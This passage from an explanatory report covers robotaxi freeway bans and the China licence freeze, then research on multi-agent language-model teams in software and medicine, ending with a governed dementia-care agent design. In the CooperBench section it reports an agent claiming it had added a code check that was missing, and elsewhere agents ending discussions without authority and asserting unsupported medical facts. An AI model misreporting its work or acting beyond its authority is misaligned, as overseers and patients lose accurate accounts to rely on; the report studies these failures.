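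The state's toughest action concerned how Waymo's cars drove on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

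Waymo had already tried to correct this fault in June, when it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognize construction zones and ramp closures, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV says it will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its corrections work. Nobody has published an explanation of why three cars made the same mistake in November, but cars with identical software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way.

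Federal authorities have done less about remote assistance, and no federal standard covers it. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the companies' practices and said he was preparing legislation. Cummings wants federal rules that guarantee backup helpers in a catastrophic failure. She and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University also propose requiring companies to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue calculation supports this idea, because a shared problem causes a larger surge in requests for help as the number of cars grows, while the team of helpers may not grow with it.

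China acted faster and across the whole industry. In April 2026 it stopped issuing new licences and told local governments to review their safety monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze kept companies from adding cars or expanding to new cities, and Apollo Go's Wuhan service stayed closed. The review ended in late June, and The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that some cities were granting permits again. Regulators let the industry resume without telling the public what went wrong, and by August passengers could call Apollo Go cars in some of Wuhan's outer districts.

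### What a stopped car must do

A minimal risk condition is the stable state that an automated car should reach when it cannot continue its trip, usually by stopping at the side of the road. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to do this if they cannot reach a helper in time. But the standard definition sets no minimum level of safety for the stopping place, and companies can disagree about whether stopping in a traffic lane is good enough.

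Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs such a minimum. He applies the industry's levels of automation, in which a level 4 system handles its own failures within the area it is built for, while a level 3 system relies on a person to take over when prompted. Smith accepts that a car is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for advice. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the right label. That label would be awkward for a robotaxi service, because nobody is in the driver's seat to take over.

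A car with a failed sensor could do more damage by crossing two lanes to reach the kerb than by stopping where it is. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily defended the Wuhan stops on similar grounds, saying they probably resulted from a safety check that had worked as intended. This argument for stopping at once is weaker if the cars had lost only their connection. Lu's car eventually pulled off the carriageway, which suggests that it could still drive. Zhu thinks the cars should ideally have pulled over from the start.

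Other drivers can usually get around one car stopped in a lane, but a hundred stopped cars can close the roads that tow trucks and ambulances need to reach them. A company that assesses the risk of stopping for each car separately will therefore underestimate the danger when many stop for the same reason.

China's draft safety standard for automated driving deals with part of this problem. Phoenix reports that the version completed in June 2026 requires a car's onboard system to carry out a reasonable response when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would cover a lost connection, as in Wuhan, and arguably also a San Francisco car whose request nobody answers. But people could still disagree about whether it is "reasonable" for a car to stop in a live lane when it could have reached the kerb.

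## When several language-model agents share a task

Language-model agents built on the same model can all make the same mistake, just as robotaxis that run the same software can all stop for the same reason. A team of agents can also lose information at every hand-off. Because of these problems, a single agent often does better with the whole job, although teams do better on some kinds of work.

### Five ways to divide the work

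Suppose a city uses language-model agents to plan a street closure. They have to read the contractor's request, reroute the buses, retime the signals and write a public notice. The city could arrange the agents in at least five ways, and medical agent teams use similar arrangements.

| Arrangement | What each agent receives | What it passes on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | The previous agent's output | Its own finished step | Agents wait for one another, and later ones inherit earlier mistakes |
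| Orchestrator with workers | One part of the task, with the background the orchestrator includes | A result, to the orchestrator | The orchestrator has to read and combine everything |
| Voting | The whole task | An answer, to a program that counts votes | Every agent repeats the same work |
| Debate | The whole task, then the other agents' answers | A revised answer each round | Every round adds more work and more text to read |
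| Peers with shared files | One part of the task and access to the files | Changes to the files, and messages | Changes can clash |

If one agent needs ten calls to its language model for a job, three agents that each do the whole job and vote need 30. Three agents that debate for three rounds need up to 90. An orchestrator that sends out three workers twice needs up to 60 worker calls plus its own. Among peers, the number of pairs that may need to coordinate grows from 6 with four agents to 28 with eight.

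In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of using several agents instead of one. It was 58% when the agents worked separately and their outputs were joined at the end, 263% for debate, and 285% for an orchestrator with workers. It was 515% for a hybrid in which the workers could also message one another.

### How errors add up

If a pipeline has five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten steps, it succeeds 60% of the time. A single agent that carries out all five steps at the same reliability also succeeds 77% of the time, but a pipeline of several agents adds four hand-offs. If each hand-off loses something essential 2% of the time, the pipeline's success rate drops from 77% to 71%.

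Checking each step helps. If a check catches half of the errors and the agent corrects them, each step becomes 97.5% reliable and the five-step job succeeds 88% of the time.

An accidental error can also spread unnoticed. Suppose the contractor's request gives the closure date as 03/05, meaning 3 May, and the first agent records it as 5 March. The other agents then plan the buses, signals and notice for 5 March. Their outputs agree, so a final check that only compares them would miss the error. To catch it, the checker has to ask the contractor, or at least find another document that shows which date format the contractor uses. Malicious messages can spread the same way.

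Reid and colleagues point out that mistakes in programming are unusually easy to recover from, because tests expose many of them quickly. A long-term plan can't be checked against a known right answer, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

Voting can correct errors if the agents make them independently. If three agents each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the chance that at least two are right is

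0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%. If the agents always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the city has paid three times for one opinion. If they give identical answers to half of the questions and independent answers to the rest, the figure is about 85%. Three copies of one model that read the same misleading document will probably share a mistake, so the full ten-point gain is unlikely in practice.

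Voting can also lower accuracy. If three agents choose between two answers and each is independently right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. With many possible answers, the wrong votes may be spread among them, letting the right answer win with fewer than half of the votes.

When agents debate, one can point out a mistake the others missed, but it can also persuade them to adopt its own mistake. Kim and colleagues cite Smit and others, who found that debate does not reliably beat simpler methods, such as sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common one.

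### Why agent teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a classification of failures called MAST. Six experts first read 150 traces from five software frameworks for agent teams. A trace is a full record of what the agents wrote and did, and these averaged more than 15,000 lines. The researchers then refined their definitions until three people who labelled traces independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

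The final collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, with failures divided into 14 types in three groups. The percentages below are shares of all the failures found, not of all runs.

| Group | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is finished (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), making a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8%) |
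| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These shares are approximate, because a language model labelled most of the traces. In a test against human experts, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs.

Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for less than 3% of the failures. In one trace, an agent in charge of a phone did not tell its supervisor what format a username needed, the supervisor didn't ask, and the login failed repeatedly. Cemri and colleagues collected traces only from teams, but a single agent can also repeat steps or stop too early, so their percentages don't measure how many of the failures came from dividing the work.

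The researchers tried two fixes on ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company. One agent had been ending discussions without the agreement of the "chief executive" agent. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. ChatDev had also approved a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. Adding a step that checked the program against the task's purpose raised the success rate by 15.6%.

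Neither repair changed the underlying model, which supports Cemri and colleagues' view that many failures come from how the team is designed. They also expect that better models alone will not remove all the failures. Their data can't show whether they are right, because they mostly used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models that are now several generations old. The seven frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, and completion rates stayed low even after the repairs.

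### Two agents on one codebase

A fair test of teamwork has to compare the team with one agent that does the same total work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features that can work together but often require changes to the same code. For example, one agent makes images editable while the other adds backups, and both have to change how the program saves an image.

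In the team condition, each agent has one feature to add and works on its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time but can't see its partner's copy. Each agent may take up to 100 actions. A program then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent has both features to add.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. The best models also failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could complete its own feature alone. So neither the difficulty of the programming nor the need to split it can fully explain the agent pairs' lower success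 rate.

The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes:

- In 42%, an agent had described its plan clearly, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One announced that it had added a check to the code, but the check was missing after the merge.
- In 26%, communication broke down, for example when an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

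Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced clashes between their edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. One pair carefully agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Their changes merged without conflict, but the program failed.

Planning early seems to reduce conflicts between agents' edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the edits conflicted in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. These are correlations, though, and agents may find it easier to plan when the task is easy to divide.

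In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent added another feature that had to work. If each feature independently worked 83% of the time, two would both work 69% of the time, and four would all work 47% of the time. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

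### When several agents do better than one

Agents can save time by searching in parallel. Four agents can finish four ten-minute searches in ten minutes instead of forty, but the success rates in these tests don't measure that saving. Separate contexts can also help, because a language model can lose track of its task as its context grows longer. A worker that reads only the bus timetable doesn't need the contractor's request and the signal plans in its context. A separate checker may also catch an error that the first agent would repeat, especially if the checker can run a test or consult the original source.

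The same separation means that no worker has all the information. Kim and colleagues tested this trade-off with nine models, five arrangements (including a single agent) and six sets of tasks. They gave teams and single agents matched computing budgets. The table shows average success rates from a revised version of the study. The "separate agents" did not communicate.

| Type of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
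|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | about 55% (separate agents) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (debate) | about 21% (separate agents) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (separate agents) | 27.8% (orchestrator) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (separate agents) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (separate agents) |
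| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (debate) | about 56% (separate agents) |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. Making an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and these extra exchanges used up the budget.

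Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, because there is less room for improvement and coordination still adds overhead. This threshold is only a rough guide, since debate helped slightly on office tasks, where the single agent was well above it, and an orchestrator reduced performance on command-line work, where the single agent was below it. The bug-fixing and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences in them mean little.

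The statistical model chose the best arrangement for 87% of configurations it had not seen, compared with 20% for random choice. It predicted the success rate itself much less well, explaining about 37% of the variation. A simpler version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of how agents coordinated added little to this prediction.

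Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. They estimated these factors from the text of the execution traces to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often tasks fail. The rate of failed tasks rose far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average and separate agents 63.0%.

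### Repeats with newer models

The strongest model that Kim and colleagues used was from 2025, and tests with newer models give similar but more detailed results. *TeamBench* (2026) used 13 models to compare single agents with teams whose members had separate roles. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest, scored 37.8% as a team and 35.6% alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did worse alone, gained 20 points from teamwork, while GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 31B each lost about five. These results fit the idea that weaker single agents have more to gain, but Opus 4.7 gained little even though its solo score was below Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold.

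Adding agents seems to reduce success less when the models are stronger. In the simulated physical tasks of *CoCoBench* (2026), average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable, while InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, fell from 16.9% to 7.7%.

The loss on CooperBench, however, remained large. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated 47 of the benchmark's tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. One agent solved 26, and two agents with the original messaging set-up solved 13, again half as many. The researchers also excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks from their full test because those tasks were broken. If neither single agents nor pairs could solve the broken tasks, those tasks would have lowered both scores in the original study without causing the gap between them.

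Even a strong model can't use information it never receives, so someone has to make sure agents are told about changes that affect their work. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which agents had to adapt to a change in how parts of a program connected. Without a signal about the change, every model scored 0.00, including a frontier model. With the signal, frontier models scored 1.00 and a small model scored 0.60.

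Pairing a model with a copy of itself doesn't help either if neither has a rule for who goes first. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents running GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in simple games. In one game, each agent waited for the other to step onto a fragile bridge, and neither crossed. The identical robotaxis at the narrow gap would get stuck for the same reason.

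How agents are organized can matter more than which model they use. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 89.9 when they built software in a pipeline and 43.0 when they reviewed one another's changes over instant messaging, as volunteers on an open-source project might. The study concludes that parallel work helps only if each piece of feedback has a clear owner, because otherwise the agents end up negotiating over whose change survives.

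### Enforcing agreements in software

Du and colleagues tried to keep agents from breaking commitments by turning agreements into rules that ordinary software enforces. If agents keep breaking one another's code, one of them can propose a rule requiring another agent to review every change to a shared interface. Once the team adopts the rule, the software assigns the reviewer and can block a change that lacks the required evidence. The rule also applies to agents that join later and have no information about the original problem.

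On the 47 CooperBench tasks, this raised the pair's score from 13 to 28, slightly above the single agent's 26. The two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance, but the recovery from 13 is substantial. In a separate test with new team members, behaviour was correct in 25.4% of cases without inherited rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. The system's developers ran these tests themselves.

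They also compared teams against a single agent on ten long software projects, using GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A requirement counted as complete only if the finished program passed every test for it.

| Set-up | Requirements completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents with peer review | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
| Structured team | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
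| Structured team with enforced rules | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

Eight agents completed about twice as many requirements as one, but used 13 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In the structured team, ordinary code chose the agents' routine next steps without calling a language model. This team nearly matched the eight-agent team's result with less than a tenth of the tokens, so most of the extra token use was avoidable.

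*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while total use kept rising with team size. For example, if two agents used 10 million tokens each and eight used 6 million each, the larger team would look efficient because it used 40% less per agent, but its total would be 48 million tokens instead of 20 million. The extra 28 million would be justified only if the work were better or finished sooner.

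## Agent teams in diagnosis and care coordination

Software developers have copied the way hospitals divide work among specialists. One language-model agent takes the patient's history, several others act as specialists, and another writes up the conclusion. Human specialists know different things because they trained differently, but agents built on the same model mostly share the same knowledge. A team of them therefore needs some other advantage, such as asking better questions or catching an early mistake.

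### One patient's route through a team

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator. In one test case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated after drinking hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrator reached the right diagnosis for $795.

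The orchestrator makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second chooses up to three tests per round. A third argues against the leading theory, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After each debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. In this case, the first doctor suggested in the opening round that a poison from inside the hospital might be the cause. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, the patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols confirmed it.

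In a clinic, separate agents might handle these stages and a physician would make the final decision. The table gives invented examples of how each hand-off could lose the vital fact.

| Stage | What it passes on | How the hand sanitizer could go missing |
|---|---|---|
| History | The patient's answers | The agent asks about medicines but not about what the patient drank |
| Specialist opinions | One opinion per specialty | The orchestrator never calls the toxicology agent |
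| Test ordering | Results | Routine blood tests come back normal, and nobody ordered the one for toxic alcohols |
| Challenge | Objections to the leading theory | The challenger receives only the evidence that supports the theory |
| Summary | One conclusion with reasons | The toxicology agent's doubts drop out because the other agents agree |
| Physician's decision | A treatment | The physician reads a confident summary and doesn't question the patient again |

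### Taking the history and calling specialists

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much diagnostic accuracy depends on the patient's history. In its simulated clinic, a doctor agent questions a patient agent and orders examinations from a measurement agent. A moderator then compares the diagnosis with the correct one. As the doctor, GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly when allowed 20 exchanges and 25% when allowed only 10. Allowing 30 lowered accuracy slightly, possibly because the record became too long to use well.

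The same doctor's score ranged from 46% to 52% depending on which model played the patient, probably because some models give more detailed answers. Scores on multiple-choice medical questions only weakly predicted scores in the simulated clinic, where the doctor first has to find the relevant facts. The models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparison with physicians is weak because only three took part, and their scores varied widely around an average of 54%.

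The next hand-off can fail because a specialist never gets the case. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for "red flags", the signs that a headache may have a dangerous cause. It has a separate agent for each of seven red flags drawn from ten clinical guidelines. An orchestrator reads the case and calls the relevant agents, which work in parallel. Each answers yes or no and gives its evidence.

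Small language models sometimes failed to call every specialist agent needed. In one example, a patient had signs of both meningeal irritation and temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head, but only the first specialist ran. The researchers added a function that looks for missing specialists and starts them. With only seven agents, a clinic could also run all of them every time, which would take more computation but prevent the orchestrator from leaving one out.

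Wu and colleagues separated the effect of teamwork from the effect of better instructions by testing a single model and a team, each with either a bare question or detailed guideline criteria. They ran these tests on five open models. The team with guideline criteria had the highest F1 score, which combines the share of red flags found with the share of reported flags that were correct. Smaller models gained more than larger ones.

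All 90 test patients had a headache with an underlying cause, but most headaches in primary care are harmless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous cause, and a system catches 19 of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would send 117 people for urgent assessment, 98 of them unnecessarily. A test without harmless headaches can't show how often a system would wrongly flag them. Some red flags were also rare in the test set. Only four patients had a focal neurological deficit, such as weakness on one side, so a single miss would cut the detection rate for that flag by 25 percentage points.

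### Accuracy and cost in Microsoft's test

The hand sanitizer case comes from a benchmark of 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The diagnostician starts with a few sentences about the patient. Another language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific question or test order. If the file lacks a result, the model generates a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A third model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counts as correct. Each visit costs $300, and the test prices come mostly from a large American health system.

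| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several orchestrator panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The orchestrator with a budget was four times as accurate as the physicians, but most of that lead comes from the underlying model. The panel without a budget beat o3 by only 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but it cut costs by 40%. Combining several panels raised accuracy significantly, though it gave up most of the saving. The panel improved accuracy by an average of 11 points across models, and weaker models gained more.

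The physicians were also at a disadvantage. All 21 were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, who would normally refer many such patients to specialists. They could not use search engines or other outside sources, partly because the published cases contain the answers. They worked on only the 56 newest cases, while the table's figures for the AI systems cover all 304, but the orchestrator did about as well on the newest ones. Nori and colleagues ask whether the AI should be compared with one physician or with a hospital team. A team seems fairer, since no single doctor has to master every specialty.

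The benchmark contains no healthy patients or patients with trivial complaints, so it can't measure how often the orchestrator would diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't have one. Nori and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the orchestrator works in ordinary care.

### Agent systems against plain models

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark study, found smaller benefits. It compared OpenManus, an open-source agent system, with Llama-4, the language model it runs on, in the AgentClinic simulation, using cases from medical licensing questions.

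| System | Correct diagnoses | Tokens per case | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | 14,576 | 32.2 seconds |
| Original OpenManus | 48.1% | 92,954 | 39.0 seconds |
| With instructions for a physician's assistant | 56.5% | 142,316 | 54.6 seconds |
| With further encouragement to use tools | 60.3% | 168,957 | 68.9 seconds |

The best version scored nearly nine points higher than Llama-4, but the gain was not statistically significant. It used almost 12 times as many tokens and took about twice as long. On cases with medical images, Llama-4 alone scored 30.0% when it had to request the images, slightly ahead of the best agent system at 29.2%.

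OpenManus answered 30.3% of a set of hard medical questions correctly, significantly more than Llama-4's 23.2%. But GPT-4.1 achieved most of that gain without an agent system, answering 28.8% correctly with about 1% of the tokens (274 per question instead of 29,150). The agent systems' safeguards filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations, or invented facts, but Liu and colleagues still found that hallucinations were common.

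The extra tokens that agent teams use are a weaker objection to them in medicine than in programming. Nori and colleagues estimate that running the model costs about 15 cents per case, while tests cost thousands of dollars. Even ten times as much would be worth paying if it prevented one unnecessary scan. A longer wait or a harmful test would matter more than the extra tokens, and a benchmark that counts only correct answers and tokens does not measure that harm.

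*A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* (Spieser, Balapour and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger gain in an oncology system, which raised decision accuracy from 30.3% to 87.2%. The division of labour probably doesn't explain the whole gain of 57 points, because an agent system can also give a model tools and reference material that it lacks when working alone. The review also reports that agent teams use 15 to 50 times as many tokens as single models.

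### Agreement that comes too early

Suppose three agents choose between two equally likely diagnoses, and each is right 80% of the time. If they work independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520

or about 98%. If the second and third agents simply repeat the first, the chance is still 80%. A physician who reads only that "all three specialists agree" can't tell the difference.

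Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for this problem in six medical agent systems. They listed ten types of failure found in records of the agents' work, then used a language model to check 14,400 cases for them. In 98.42% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because a case counted if this happened even once, and the repeated view was sometimes correct.

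Other findings are more worrying. In 16.63% of cases, an agent stated a fact or described part of an image without support from the source. One agent chose the right answer to a question about an image but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp, and later discussion built on the mistake. In 28.76% of cases, the final answer relied too much on an agent's role, such as "lead specialist", and too little on its evidence. As the discussion went on, this problem rose from 35.30% of the checks at the first summary to 68.75% at the third.

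An incorrect majority overruled a correct minority in 5.11% of cases. This can happen only when the agents disagree and at least one is right, so the rate among such disagreements must be higher. In the hospital patient's case, this would happen if one agent suspected poisoning, two blamed antibiotics, and the summary recommended stopping the antibiotics without mentioning the hand sanitizer.

The exact rates are uncertain because the auditor also makes mistakes. Medical experts checked 200 failures it had reported and rejected 48, and they found six failures among 200 items it had passed. Zhu and colleagues also compared the six systems with single models. Results were mixed, and teams often did worse where the single model was already strong, much as in the general tests of agent teams.

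Some systems add an agent whose job is to disagree. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) describes one, the Catfish Agent. In one example, it plays a kidney specialist and raises specific objections after the other agents agree too soon. The moderator then changes a wrong answer to the right one. A few successful cases don't show how often the method helps, and an agent that must always object could talk a team out of a correct diagnosis. It seems safer to collect each agent's opinion before the discussion starts and keep any disagreement in the summary. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat a unanimous recommendation as a hypothesis to check.

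### What happens when physicians get the advice

A diagnostic system helps patients only if it improves what physicians do. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this for acute stroke in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*. Treatments for acute stroke include drugs that dissolve a clot and a procedure that removes it. In their framework, one agent summarizes the case, a second works through four diagnostic steps, and a third restricts the answer to four options.

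The framework improved treatment recommendations for all the models tested. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy, for example, rose from 72.4% to 82.5%. Across models, the share of cases with an omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%, and the share with a hallucination from 33.6% to 20.6%.

The researchers also enrolled 161 patients and randomly assigned their cases to review with or without AI advice. Twelve physicians made treatment decisions, which matched those of the hospital's multidisciplinary team 73.1% of the time without advice and 88.6% with it. Agreement rose most among junior doctors from outside the specialty, from 60.0% to 84.6%.

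This result is more precise than the study's design seems to allow. Yan and colleagues write that one physician judged each case once, which would give 161 decisions. They report that advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.86 (95% confidence interval 2.27 to 3.60). A simple calculation with 161 decisions gives a much wider interval, roughly 1.2 to 6.7. The published interval would fit about 2,000 decisions, close to the number 12 physicians would make if each judged every case.

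The study also compared AI advice with no AI advice, so it can't show that a team of agents advises physicians better than a single model does. It measured decisions, not patients' recovery.

The few other randomized studies from 2026 leave the same question open. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared care assisted by AMIE, Google's experimental medical system, with usual care. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 participants assessed written kidney cases with or without feedback from a language model. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, a systematic review, classifies only 12 of its 58 sources as core evidence on medical agents. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) finds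 that the case for clinical use is strongest where agents use validated calculators or guidelines under human oversight.

Advice also takes time to review. In *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used five agents to update order sets, the ready-made lists of tests and drugs that clinicians order for a particular condition. The agents searched medical literature, checked medicines and proposed changes. Three physicians rated 96 of the suggestions and found 54% highly accurate but only 19% highly useful. A reviewer given a long list of correct but unhelpful suggestions may well stop reading carefully.

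Another 639 suggestions went to one physician, who also found 19% useful. A filter trained on the physicians' ratings removed 29% of these suggestions while keeping 92% of the useful ones, so about a quarter of the remaining suggestions were useful. Running the agents cost 29 to 58 cents per order set. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where the study took place, has 1,496 order sets, so a full run would cost less than $900. It would also produce about 15,000 suggestions, at about ten per order set, which would take a physician 250 hours to review at one minute each.

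### Tasks that nobody closes

Care can fail when nobody carries out a correct decision. A clinic may order a test and never follow up on the result, or send a referral that the other clinic never accepts. Hospitals have started to assign such work to agents. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* mentions Duke Health's plan for agents to handle cardiology scheduling requests, and agents at Ochsner Health that continuously review primary care doctors' patient lists.

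Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, propose a design for people who live at home. They cite a survey of 88 people with dementia whose care was split among several providers, in which 18% reported poor follow-up of test results. Their design lets a language model propose an action, but ordinary software decides whether the action may go ahead. It has five levels of authority:

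| Level | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Observe and record | Log a routine event at home |
| A1 | Propose or explain | Suggest a review of changed sleep patterns |
| A2 | Take a reversible step that the care plan already allows | Give a reminder |
| A3 | Act only after a named person approves | Share a summary with a professional |
| A4 | Never act alone | Diagnose, change medication, restrain someone or deny a service |

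For each proposed action, the software checks consent (C), the roles of the people involved (R), permission (P) and data quality (Q). Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the action needs

C × R × P × Q = 1

A single failure makes the product zero, however useful the action might be. The action's risk must also fall within a set range. The planner weighs the expected benefit against possible harm, extra work and uncertainty only after these conditions are met. This order prevents an agent from bypassing a patient's consent to save staff time.

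The system keeps four kinds of memory. Episodic memory records what happened and who reported it. Semantic memory holds the current care plan, contacts and consents. Working memory lists unfinished tasks with their owners and deadlines, and outcome memory records what people or tools have confirmed. Every change to the shared record creates a new version, so an agent can't act on an outdated care plan.

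Suppose a medication dispenser records no dose one evening. The person may have missed the dose or taken it elsewhere, or the dispenser may be faulty. The agent checks the care plan and any known device faults, then sends a reminder if the plan allows one. A delivery receipt shows only that the message arrived. If a carer agrees to look into it, the carer owns the task, which stays open until someone reports the required outcome. If nobody replies, the system tries the next approved contact and keeps the task open. Closing the task doesn't prove that the person took the medicine, which is a clinical question.

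Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 short scenarios, including a delayed test result, a withdrawn consent and a repeated alert. The full system passed all 18. A simple rule that responds to each event passed two, and a planner without memory or permission checks passed one. The researchers then removed one component at a time from the full system.

| Component removed | Traces passed | What went wrong |
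|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | 17 of 18 | A repeated alert caused the same action twice |
| Semantic memory | 16 of 18 | The system could contact people without current consent or authority |
| Working memory | 12 of 18 | All six unresolved tasks disappeared |
| Outcome memory | 12 of 18 | None of the five completed tasks had a recorded outcome, and an old request reopened |
| Permission checks | 13 of 18 | Five forbidden actions went ahead |
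| Version check | 16 of 18 | The system accepted two outdated instructions |

These results show that each component works as designed. They are weak evidence about care, because the designers also wrote the traces, and the two simpler systems lacked features that the traces required. The test used no patient data. It used simulated tools and fixed the proposed actions in advance, so it did not measure how well a language model would interpret events in a real home.

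Better coordination may not keep people out of hospital either. Medda and Gong cite a review that found, with high certainty, that case management did not reduce hospital admissions for people with dementia. They recommend first running the system alongside existing services without letting it act, and measuring false alarms and the time staff and families spend on it.

### Delivery robots that share lifts

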